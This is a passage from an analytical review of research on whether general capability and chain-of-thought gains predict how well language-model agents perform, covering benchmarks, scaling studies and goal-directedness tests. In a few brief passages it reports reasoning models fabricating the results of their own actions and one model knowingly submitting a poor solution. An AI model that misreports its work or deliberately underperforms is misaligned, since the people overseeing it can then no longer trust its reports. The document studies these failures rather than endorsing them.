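| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
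| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

These are good results for a test that costs less than a hundredth as much as a full agent evaluation. Even with 25 questions, the average error was 4.02 points.

However, the small error of 2.09 points on SWE-bench Verified is not strong evidence of accurate prediction, because Lasso was off by only 2.82 points on the same benchmark and could hardly rank the models at all. The 14 models probably had such similar scores that almost any sensible guess would have come close. The rank correlation of 0.67 is more informative, and it is the lowest of the four.

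The selected questions came from different places for each agent benchmark:

| Agent benchmark | Largest sources of the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| GAIA | Planning (37), following precise instructions (26) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Understanding web pages from images (34), visual puzzles (29) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Planning (22), finding relevant code in a project (20), following complex instructions (18) |
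| SWT-Bench | Planning (56), understanding web pages from images (34) |

The choice for GAIA makes sense because each answer has to meet many conditions. The choice for SWE-bench Verified is odd because the benchmark consists of written problem reports and code, yet at least 63 of the 100 questions that best predicted its scores involve images. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all of the 14 models do well on short programming exercises, so these no longer distinguish between them, while the visual questions still do.

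This makes it risky to read the table as a list of the skills an agent needs. Visual puzzle scores probably predict bug fixing because the developers whose models were best at visual puzzles in early 2026 also had the best coding agents, not because agents use the same skill to fix bugs. If so, the prediction would fail for a model with excellent coding skills and poor vision. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 they used, and recommend updating the set regularly.

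PACE supports part 3 in one respect, because tests that didn't require models to take actions predicted how well recent models would perform as agents. But PACE used each agent benchmark's results to choose a separate set of questions for that benchmark. A single measure of general capability would probably have predicted agent performance less accurately.

It also leaves out the scaffold, which *Agent psychometrics* (2026) takes into account. That study uses item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. In simplified form, with the agent's ability split into two parts, the model is:

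P(success) = σ(ability of the model + contribution of the scaffold − difficulty of the task)

This sum predicted the results of new combinations of model and scaffold almost as well as possible. So a stronger model tends to be stronger in any scaffold, and a better scaffold tends to help every model. The sum can't represent cases where a model does unusually well in a particular scaffold, as in METR's preliminary finding that GPT-5 did better in Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct. Since the predictions were good without them, such cases are probably the exception. The sum alone doesn't show whether models or scaffolds matter more, which depends on how much each varies.

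### Forecasts from February 2025

A harder test is to predict the scores of models that don't exist yet. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, working at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the research programme MATS, published such forecasts. They first extended the trend in the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' replies. Then they used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into agent scores.

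The study compared several measures of capability on 38 existing models. The first principal component predicted benchmark scores best, with a typical error of 6.8 points, followed by the Chatbot Arena rating (8.0), training compute (10.2) and release date (14.6). The study used the Chatbot Arena rating for its forecasts because nearly all of the leading models had one.

For SWE-bench Verified, they made one forecast for a simple scaffold and another for the best public scaffolds. This made a big difference at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The forecasts were:

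| | Score in January 2026 | Date of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | January 2028 |
| Best public scaffolds | 87% | March 2026 |

The forecast for the best scaffolds was quite accurate. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, solved about 81% of the problems in Anthropic's tests, somewhat less than the forecast for January. The best model had reached 97% by September 2026. The forecast for a simple scaffold was much too low. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, solved 64.9% in the plain mini-SWE-agent scaffold, only 8 points less than in Anthropic's own scaffold, so most of the advantage of elaborate scaffolds had disappeared.

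Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too cautious because their method didn't account for reasoning models, which were new at the time. Developers have also since trained their models more heavily on agent tasks, which would raise agent scores without necessarily raising the ratings people give to chat replies. Either change would alter the relationship between general capability and agent performance that the forecast relied on. Some of the later scores may also be too high because the models had seen the original fixes during training.

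The researchers also made forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, using METR's results for eight models. They estimated that agents would match the human experts' baseline around December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Eight models are too few for even a good method to estimate the date precisely.

### Similar exam scores, very different agents

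A finding in *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. The team, at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is not the one behind ASAP. It used developers' published results to compare about a dozen base models' scores on common tests with the agent scores of their post-trained versions.

Most of the correlations were weak, and many were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, had scores spanning 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 were about equally good at fixing software, although GLM-4.5's base model scored below 80 on the maths word problems of GSM8K and the other two base models scored above 92.

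Part of the explanation is that these models were too similar on the ordinary tests. If all the models know roughly the same amount, differences in knowledge can't explain why some are better agents. Ruan and colleagues compared models ranging from very weak ones to GPT-4, and over such a range almost any test will separate good agents from bad ones. General capability can therefore predict agent scores well across all models but badly among the leading ones.

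The APTBench team measured capability before post-training and agent performance after it, whereas Ruan and colleagues and the PACE team gave the ordinary tests and the agent tasks to the same post-trained models. Differences between the developers' post-training methods therefore also affected the APTBench results. On the strictest reading of part 3, "the underlying model" means the base model, and the APTBench results count against that claim, at least for models of similar strength.

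The researchers then built a test that base models can take and that resembles agent work more closely. They turned successful runs by people and agents into almost 6,000 multiple-choice and completion questions. In one type, the model sees the beginning of a run and chooses the best plan for the next step. In another, it writes the next command. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions.

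Developers can therefore tell quite early which base models will make good agents, but only with a test that resembles the tasks the agents will do. This is useful to them, but it gives little support to part 3, because the questions measure knowledge of how agents work, and some of them come from SWE-bench Lite, which is closely related to the benchmark whose scores they are supposed to predict.

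### Model size and training compute

Size is a cruder measure of capability than test scores, but it has the advantage that researchers can vary it while keeping the training method the same. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this at Alibaba in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*. They trained models of three sizes to research questions on the web, using large amounts of artificial agent data before the usual fine-tuning. The average accuracy on their benchmarks was:

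| Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.4% |
| 4 billion | 32.7% |
| 30 billion | 48.9% |

That is a gain of roughly six points for every doubling in size. Three models are too few to establish a law, but the larger ones clearly scored higher.

Size is a poor predictor of agent performance when models are trained differently. The 30-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi K2 (29.6%), although DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 about a trillion. Training also made a large difference at a fixed size. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Qwen's own post-trained version of the 30-billion model scored 0.5%. The base model scored 28.6% after Su and colleagues fine-tuned it on agent trajectories, and 39.9% when they also trained it on the additional agent data before fine-tuning. The Kuaishou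 team's results with two sizes of Qwen3 are consistent with this.

APTBench suggests that the benefit of size may level off. On its software questions, Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 24.3, 38.8 and 41.6, and the 30-billion model also scored 41.6. The 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token, which may explain why it did no better than the 8-billion model. On the web research questions, it scored about three points higher than the 8-billion model.

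Models of similar size again scored very differently, with Qwen3-4B at 38.8 on the software questions and SmolLM3-3B at 24.3. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to whether the developers had prepared their pretraining data with agents in mind. But the two models differ in many other ways, including general capability, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of agent data.

Pretraining compute depends on a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 models to estimate how high a score developers can reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute. They defined this ceiling as the score that only 2% of models with the same compute exceed. It followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased.

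At 10²⁴ training calculations, roughly enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, the ceiling was 83% for following precise instructions, 56% for hard knowledge questions and 54% for competition maths. On four of the six benchmarks, the ceiling hardly moved as newer models came out, so better post-training got little more out of the same compute. In maths, the ceiling kept rising. The estimated best score that a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On the hard knowledge questions, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

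None of the six benchmarks tests agents, so the study can't show which pattern agent performance follows. The maths pattern seems more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the ceiling on knowledge questions but far below it in maths, so post-training adds a lot in maths. The comparison of MiMo-V2.5 before and after post-training suggests that it also adds a lot for agents. If agent tasks do behave like maths, compute limits an agent's performance only while post-training methods stay the same.

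### How progress over time inflates correlations

Across 15 benchmarks covering both ordinary and agent tasks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This looks like strong support for a common factor, because a model's results on a maths test predict its coding results almost as well as they predict its results on another maths test.

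But correlations like these are partly a result of progress over time. Suppose the average model gains 20 points a year in both maths and web browsing. Among models from the same year, scores vary by about 5 points around the average, and the two skills are unrelated. Across four years of models, the correlation between the two skills would still be 0.95.

Epoch AI warns about this effect and gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. The correlation is of little help in predicting which of two models released in the same month will be the better agent, which is usually what someone choosing a model wants to know.

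However, progress over time can't fully explain the correlation. Ruan and colleagues found that general capability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute within a single model family, where models usually come out together. Su and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one project and found large differences in agent performance. PACE also largely avoids the problem because its 14 models all came out between mid-2025 and early 2026, so its correlation is better evidence than a higher one over a longer period would be.

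PACE's weakness is the small number of models. By a rough calculation, its rank correlation of 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified, based on 14 models, is compatible with a true value anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. Epoch AI's correlations have the same problem, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. PACE's result also depends on resampling the agent tasks many times to reduce the effect of noise in the agent scores. Without this step, the correlation drops to 0.39.

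### Agentic skill as a separate dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that general capability doesn't explain, which would be random noise if general capability were all that mattered. The analysis uses the data behind Epoch AI's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks, several of them for agents. The first component captured about half of the variation, less than in the studies above. Its large weights were all positive and fairly similar. The weight for SWE-bench Verified (0.23) was not far below the weight for the exam questions in GPQA Diamond (0.30), so doing well as a coding agent is part of the general pattern.

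The next component separated agent tasks from maths and vision. It gave large positive weights to benchmarks in which the model does office work, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio. It gave negative weights to two tests of visual understanding and the hardest problems in FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, which is why it was named "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

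This component measures how much better a model is at agent tasks, compared with maths and vision, than its general capability would suggest. A high score doesn't mean that the model is a better agent in absolute terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest and GPT-5 lowest, although GPT-5 is much newer and more capable.

The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the table with estimates because most models haven't taken most of the tests. But the pattern fits the general view in the field of Anthropic's priorities, since the company has put a lot of effort into agentic coding. APTBench reports something similar in other models. GLM-4.5 and LongCat-Flash did well on agent benchmarks for coding, customer service and other tasks, although they did not stand out on ordinary tests.

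Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers work on each separately.

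The difference matters for part 3 because a more capable model is automatically a better agent only if the link between general capability and agent performance is deep. If the link is contingent, general capability predicts agent scores only as long as developers keep training their models for both. A developer who neglected agent tasks could produce a model that does well on exams but performs poorly as an agent.

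Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training environments as somewhat stronger evidence. The training experiments also support the contingent world, since Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model would hardly have gone from 0.5% to almost 40% on BrowseComp if only general capability mattered. Other evidence supports a deep factor. When Zhang and colleagues broke their models' scores into components, only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute, so more compute seems to improve many abilities together.

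Agent performance probably depends on both pretraining compute, which raises a broad range of abilities, and targeted training, which determines how much of those abilities the model shows when it has to act. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for, to see whether general capability still predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

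### The gain from chain-of-thought as a predictor

Part 2 of the claim would be supported if the gain from chain-of-thought predicted agent performance better than general capability alone does. Ruan and colleagues predicted the gain itself rather than using it as a predictor. They tested base models on GSM8K with and without worked reasoning in the prompt and fitted a curve to each set of results, using 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model. The two curves accurately predicted the results of 30 larger models, and the distance between the curves gave the gain from chain-of-thought.

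The gain from written reasoning grew as models became more capable. It was most closely tied to general knowledge and programming, while better common sense didn't necessarily increase it. Programming also mattered most in predicting agent scores, so the models that gain from written reasoning probably overlap a good deal with those that make good agents. But they would overlap even if written reasoning did nothing for an agent, because the gain and agent performance depend on the same underlying capabilities.

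Ruan and colleagues did not use the gain from chain-of-thought to predict agent scores, and neither did PACE, APTBench or the February 2025 forecasts. Their results therefore can't show whether the gain improves predictions based on general capability. A direct test would compare two predictions for the same models, one from general capability alone and one that also includes the gain. If the second were no better for models not used to fit either one, part 2 would contribute little beyond part 3.

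Such a test would be harder to run now than in 2024, because the best models need to write out their steps for fewer problems. The result also might not favour part 2, because the Kuaishou team's long-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did so badly as an agent.

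## Capable models that still act poorly

According to part 3 of the claim, the underlying model's capability is the main limit on an agent. This would be doubtful if models often had every skill a task needs and still failed to use them. The Kuaishou team's long-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B looks like such a case, but an agent that fails may lack a skill that nobody measured. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure can reflect limited capability even when the agent appears not to be pursuing its goal.

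Changing something that adds no skill, such as the prompt's wording or the action format, is one way to tell whether a model lacks a skill or has it but fails to use it. If performance jumps, the model already had the skill. If only a stronger model or more training helps, the simpler explanation is that the model lacked it.

### Measuring the skills separately

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested models on the parts of a task, predicted from the results how well they should do on the whole task, and compared that prediction with the models' actual performance. They treat the shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness, defined as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

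The tasks take place in a text world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The agent can measure a block any number of times, but each reading is off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the height. In the simplest task, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

The skill this requires is estimating heights, so the researchers also gave each model a task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average result of 10,000 simulations is the height the model should reach if it uses its skill fully. The score is:

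GD = (actual height − random height) / (predicted height − random height)

"Random height" is the average height for two blocks picked at random. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its skill, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 7 cm high, so the best tower is 18 cm. These are the average heights for three ways of choosing:

| Way of choosing | Average tower |
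|---|---|
| At random | 16.67 cm |
| One reading per block | 17.82 cm |
| Average of nine readings per block | 18.00 cm |

If a model takes nine readings when it only has to estimate a height, its predicted tower is 18.00 cm. If it takes only one reading per block in the tower task, it picks the wrong pair in about one run in six and its towers average 17.82 cm. Its score is 1.15 / 1.33, or about 0.86. A model that never takes more than one reading, even when it only has to estimate a height, would build equally tall towers but score 1, because it is doing as well as it can.

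In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness, while most of the others clearly fell short on at least some tasks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, then built a poor tower without taking them. A single reading was unreliable, since in another run the same model measured one block four times and got results between 7.08 and 10.20 cm.

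In a harder task, the model received the heights in advance and had to plan and build two towers of roughly equal height while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly from a given plan, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan.

Longer contexts could explain some of this, since models often get worse as the context grows. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of the task one by one in a single conversation, which made the context at least as long as in the normal task. The models generally did better when a person chose the next part and let them finish it. So they could measure well enough, but often stopped too early when measuring wasn't a separate task.

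Encouragement didn't solve the problem. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below the prediction.

Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, so the failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the task. But judging when the evidence is good enough is arguably a skill too, and the separate tests may not have fully measured it. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, in which case a low score partly reflects a conflict between that training and the task. I expect both the skill and the training to matter in ordinary agent work, where nobody tells the agent how many files to read before it edits one.

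The eight models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. The researchers tried some reasoning models, but these often made up the results of their own actions. Current coding agents seem better at checking, at least in simple ways. For example, the post-trained MiMo-V2.5 ran tests in nearly all of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. The 2026 study of goal-directedness still found that its agent was sensitive to goal-like cues irrelevant to the task, although the agent coped well with changes that didn't affect difficulty.

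### Naming the right choice and taking another

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote down what it should do and then did something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a game with several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around an average the player doesn't know, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. Pressing only the best button so far is risky because an untried one may be better.

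The researchers tested Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten buttons and no written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. With chain-of-thought, the smallest model tried 40% and the other two tried 65%. They stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and mostly stuck with the best one they had found.

This could mean that the models didn't know a good strategy. To test this, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest one to write out a standard algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), calculate its values and act on them. UCB scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks each time the player presses that button, and untried buttons come first because the player knows nothing about them.

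The model identified the correct button in 87% of its written calculations. When the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. For example, it might correctly work out that an untried blue button has the highest value, then press the red one because red has given high rewards.

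This matters for part 2, the claim that the models a loop can turn into agents are the ones that benefit from chain-of-thought. Gemma2 did benefit, exploring far more with chain-of-thought than without it, but its written reasoning only weakly influenced the action that followed.

Two changes helped a lot:

- **Trying every button first.** When the software made sure that the model tried every button at the start, the 27-billion model did almost as well as UCB. It could use the information but hadn't collected it.
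- **Training.** Reinforcement learning made the smallest model explore more. An extra reward for untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Training it to imitate runs of the UCB algorithm brought it close to UCB's own performance.

The first result suggests that the gap was not mainly due to a lack of skill at comparing rewards. The second suggests that the missing habit is fairly easy to train, at least for one kind of game. A defender of part 3 could still call exploration a capability that Gemma2 lacked, but a test of written reasoning wouldn't reveal that lack, since the model passed one 87% of the time.

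Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any, and Gemma2 is not a reasoning model. When trained with 512 tokens per step to think, the smallest model did as well as the trained 9-billion-parameter model, so longer chains of thought may narrow the gap between what a model knows and what it does. They haven't closed it in every case. Claude Opus 4.5 knowingly submitted a poor solution in one of METR's runs, though a single run doesn't show how common the problem is in newer models.

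### Thinking instead of looking

More thinking can also do harm if it replaces looking. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied agents that rely on their own reasoning when they could get an answer from the environment. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold and found three patterns:

- The agent plans at length and does very little.
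- It issues a whole series of actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- It ends the task because it has predicted the outcome, without checking.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated almost 4,000 trajectories for these patterns on a scale from 0 to 10, without information about whether the agent had solved the task. Its ratings agreed well with those of four human experts on 20 trajectories.

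Models with higher overthinking ratings solved fewer tasks. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among other models. Reasoning models had an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. The paper describes this as nearly three times as high, which doesn't match its own figures. Smaller models overthought more than larger ones, which suggests that weaker models often overthink more.

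That makes the correlation hard to interpret. An agent that can't understand the code may plan endlessly because it is stuck, and then the overthinking is a symptom of low capability. The results for a single model, OpenAI's o1, are more useful because they avoid comparing strong models with weak ones:

| Set-up for o1 | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort, one run | 21.0% | $400 |
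| Low effort, the less overthinking of two runs | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, the least overthinking of three runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| High reasoning effort, one run | 29.1% | $1,400 |
| High effort with native function calling | 47.7% | – |

Picking the run with less overthinking helped, so the rating helps predict success even among runs of the same model. This may be partly because the judge gives worse ratings to runs that ended too soon or went badly in other ways. o1 overthought slightly less with high reasoning effort (2.4) than with low effort (2.8), so the amount of thinking alone doesn't explain the problem.

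Native function calling, which lets a model request tools in a format its developer has built in instead of following instructions in the prompt, had the largest effect. o1's success rate rose by almost 19 points and its overthinking rating fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains all of this, because o1 improved only from 36% to 41% on a separate benchmark of tool use. Still, the weights were the same, so the model must have had much of the skill already, and a low score in the first format would have understated what it could do.

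This kind of failure seems much less common in the best coding agents now, since extra thinking made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Forced thinking still slightly hurt customer service agents, so the effect of thinking probably depends on the task. I don't think the early 2025 results show a lasting weakness of reasoning models, because many of those models were new to tool use and their developers had trained them mainly to solve problems in a single reply.

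### Research without a question

In the tasks so far, the agent knew its goal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, gave agents a database and hardly any instructions beyond the name of a person or company to analyse. The agent had to decide what to investigate, query the data with code, and stop when it thought it had found enough. The researchers call this ability investigatory intelligence and distinguish it from executional intelligence, the ability to carry out a task set by someone else.

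Their benchmark, DDR-Bench, uses hospital records, data from wearable devices and the financial reports of American companies. For each patient, user or company, the researchers listed facts that the data could support, for a total of 2,058. They took most of these facts from accompanying text that the agent never saw. For instance, a doctor's notes might supply the facts for a patient whose lab results are in the database. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then checked how many of the facts the agent's findings supported.

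Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest average score at 47.7%, and no other model reached 40%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8%, GPT-5.2 scored 37.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25.0%. Liu and colleagues examined 206 errors by hand and attributed 58% to too little exploration. Some agents never opened the relevant tables, while others found the right data but didn't follow it up.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by less than 3%, and smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. Longer context windows didn't help consistently either. The later Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next models explored for more rounds on two of the three databases and reached a higher ceiling on the third. The researchers conclude that scaling isn't enough and attribute the newer models' improvement to training in reasoning and agent work.

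This is decent evidence that size does little for a model that hasn't been trained to explore. The explanation is less certain, because the Qwen generations differ in much more than agent training. Liu and colleagues also compare the models by activated parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Qwen3-Next activates only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters, so it isn't really a small model. A controlled test would give one base model different kinds of post-training, or give models of several sizes the same agent training. Su and colleagues did the latter for web research, and the larger models scored much higher. The two results are compatible if extra capability helps an agent only after training has taught it to explore.

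The researchers also gave Qwen3-Next-80B explicit questions about the facts on the list. The columns without questions count the facts in the agent's notes after each step and in its final report:

| Data | No question, notes | No question, final report | Explicit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 16.8% | 20.8% | 27.1% |
| Company reports | 45.6% | 31.1% | 70.6% |
| Wearable devices | 35.4% | 32.9% | 32.0% |
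| Average | 32.6% | 28.3% | 43.2% |

When asked questions about company reports, the model could find many more facts than it had found by itself. But a question removes the need for initiative and also reveals what the graders are looking for, so a human analyst would score higher with the questions too. For data from wearable devices, questions didn't help at all, so the model probably lacked the skill to draw the right conclusions from it.

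More reasoning also had mixed effects here. When Qwen3-Next-80B reasoned more in each round, it investigated company reports for 12 rounds instead of 28. Its notes covered fewer of the facts (36.4% instead of 45.6%), but its final reports covered more (37.3% instead of 31.1%). The model seems to have gathered less information but used it better.

DDR-Bench is narrow. It covers three databases, two tools and a scaffold with no planning, and its lists can't contain every useful finding. Liu and colleagues checked for this by having a model compare the usefulness of the agents' findings outside the lists, which produced nearly the same ranking. That makes the ranking more credible, but it doesn't show that 47.7% is a poor score, since the agent may have found many other useful things.

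Good models from late 2025 clearly had this weakness, but it is less clear whether the best models of late 2026 still do. In METR's November tests, models failed at a similarly open task, designing new tests for AI systems. That task also requires research judgement, so the failure may have had little to do with exploration.

### Whether language models had agency all along

Some people see failures like these as signs of a deeper limit. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argues that genuine agency means staying on target over a long chain of steps, even when the problem no longer resembles anything in the training data. On this view, language models were as bad at this in March 2025 as in the GPT-3.5 era, and had only learned more templates, which let them handle slightly longer tasks before they went off target.

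*A Bear Case* also treats the effort that developers put into scaffolds and training as evidence that language models lack agency. It argues that if the models had even a seed of agency, the simplest set-up from early 2023 would have brought it out. Its example is AutoGPT, a program that ran a model in a loop towards a goal set by the user.

In the comments under the post, the argument becomes a comparison with chain-of-thought:

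1. "Let's think step by step" improved benchmark scores almost as soon as people tried it, so the ability to reason was already there.
2. People have tried just as hard to prompt models into being agents, and no prompt has had a similar effect.
3. If pretraining produced agency, it should have appeared by itself in some model by now, with GPT-4 a natural candidate.
4. So agency probably isn't latent in these models.

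The best reply in the comments questions the first step. The short reasoning that prompts produced in 2022 was very different from the long reasoning of o1 or DeepSeek-R1, in which the model tries an approach, gives it up and avoids similar dead ends later. No prompt reliably produced long reasoning of this kind. It took reinforcement learning, and researchers found only afterwards that about 1,000 examples were enough to bring it out in an ordinary model. Before 2024, someone could have used the same argument to conclude that long reasoning wasn't latent either. A model may need to be much larger to show an ability spontaneously than to show it after a little training.

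Another reply was that agency was already improving and would keep improving as developers trained models in many different environments. The counterargument was that such training would let models handle longer tasks only at steeply rising cost, and would never teach them a general method for tasks of any length.

The second step of the argument has some support. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to try hard helped only somewhat. But PaLM could play household games in a simple loop, and recent base models can fix some real software, though with help from solved examples, borrowed steps or agent data in pretraining. So prompting did get models to act as agents on short tasks, much as it got them to do short reasoning. The argument is stronger for long tasks, because nobody has shown a base model working reliably for hours on prompting alone.

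The argument implies that newer models would manage only marginally more tasks, and that forecast has done badly. The best models' time horizon has grown from around an hour when Ruthenis wrote the post to reportedly about a working week. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, as *A Bear Case* pointed out, and that may well inflate the numbers. But it can't explain most of the growth, since the tasks were also tidy in 2025.

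This success doesn't prove that agency was latent in the base models. The agents of late 2026 were trained heavily on agent tasks, which may have taught them abilities the base models lacked. The skeptical argument combines the claim that pretraining doesn't produce sustained agency with the claim that further training can't produce it either. The first claim is still open, but the second now looks wrong for tasks with a clear goal and a way to check the result.

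Ruthenis has since put more weight on the limits of training. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* accepts that larger models are better at almost everything, including skills that are hard to measure, but argues that reinforcement learning works only where a computer can check the result and that the skills it teaches don't carry over to other areas. This position is more defensible, and the low scores on DDR-Bench are at least consistent with it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* also lists being "unagentic" among AI's remaining limitations, but predicts that time horizons will keep growing exponentially.

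To test directly whether agent ability is latent in a base model, researchers could start with a large one whose training data contains no agent trajectories. They would fine-tune it on about 1,000 examples of one kind of agent work, such as booking travel, and then give it long tasks of a different kind, such as fixing software. If it stayed on track for hours, most of the ability must have come from pretraining, because the examples could hardly have taught it everything it needed. If it failed while a model with extensive agent training succeeded, that would support the skeptics much more strongly than the lack of a good prompt does.
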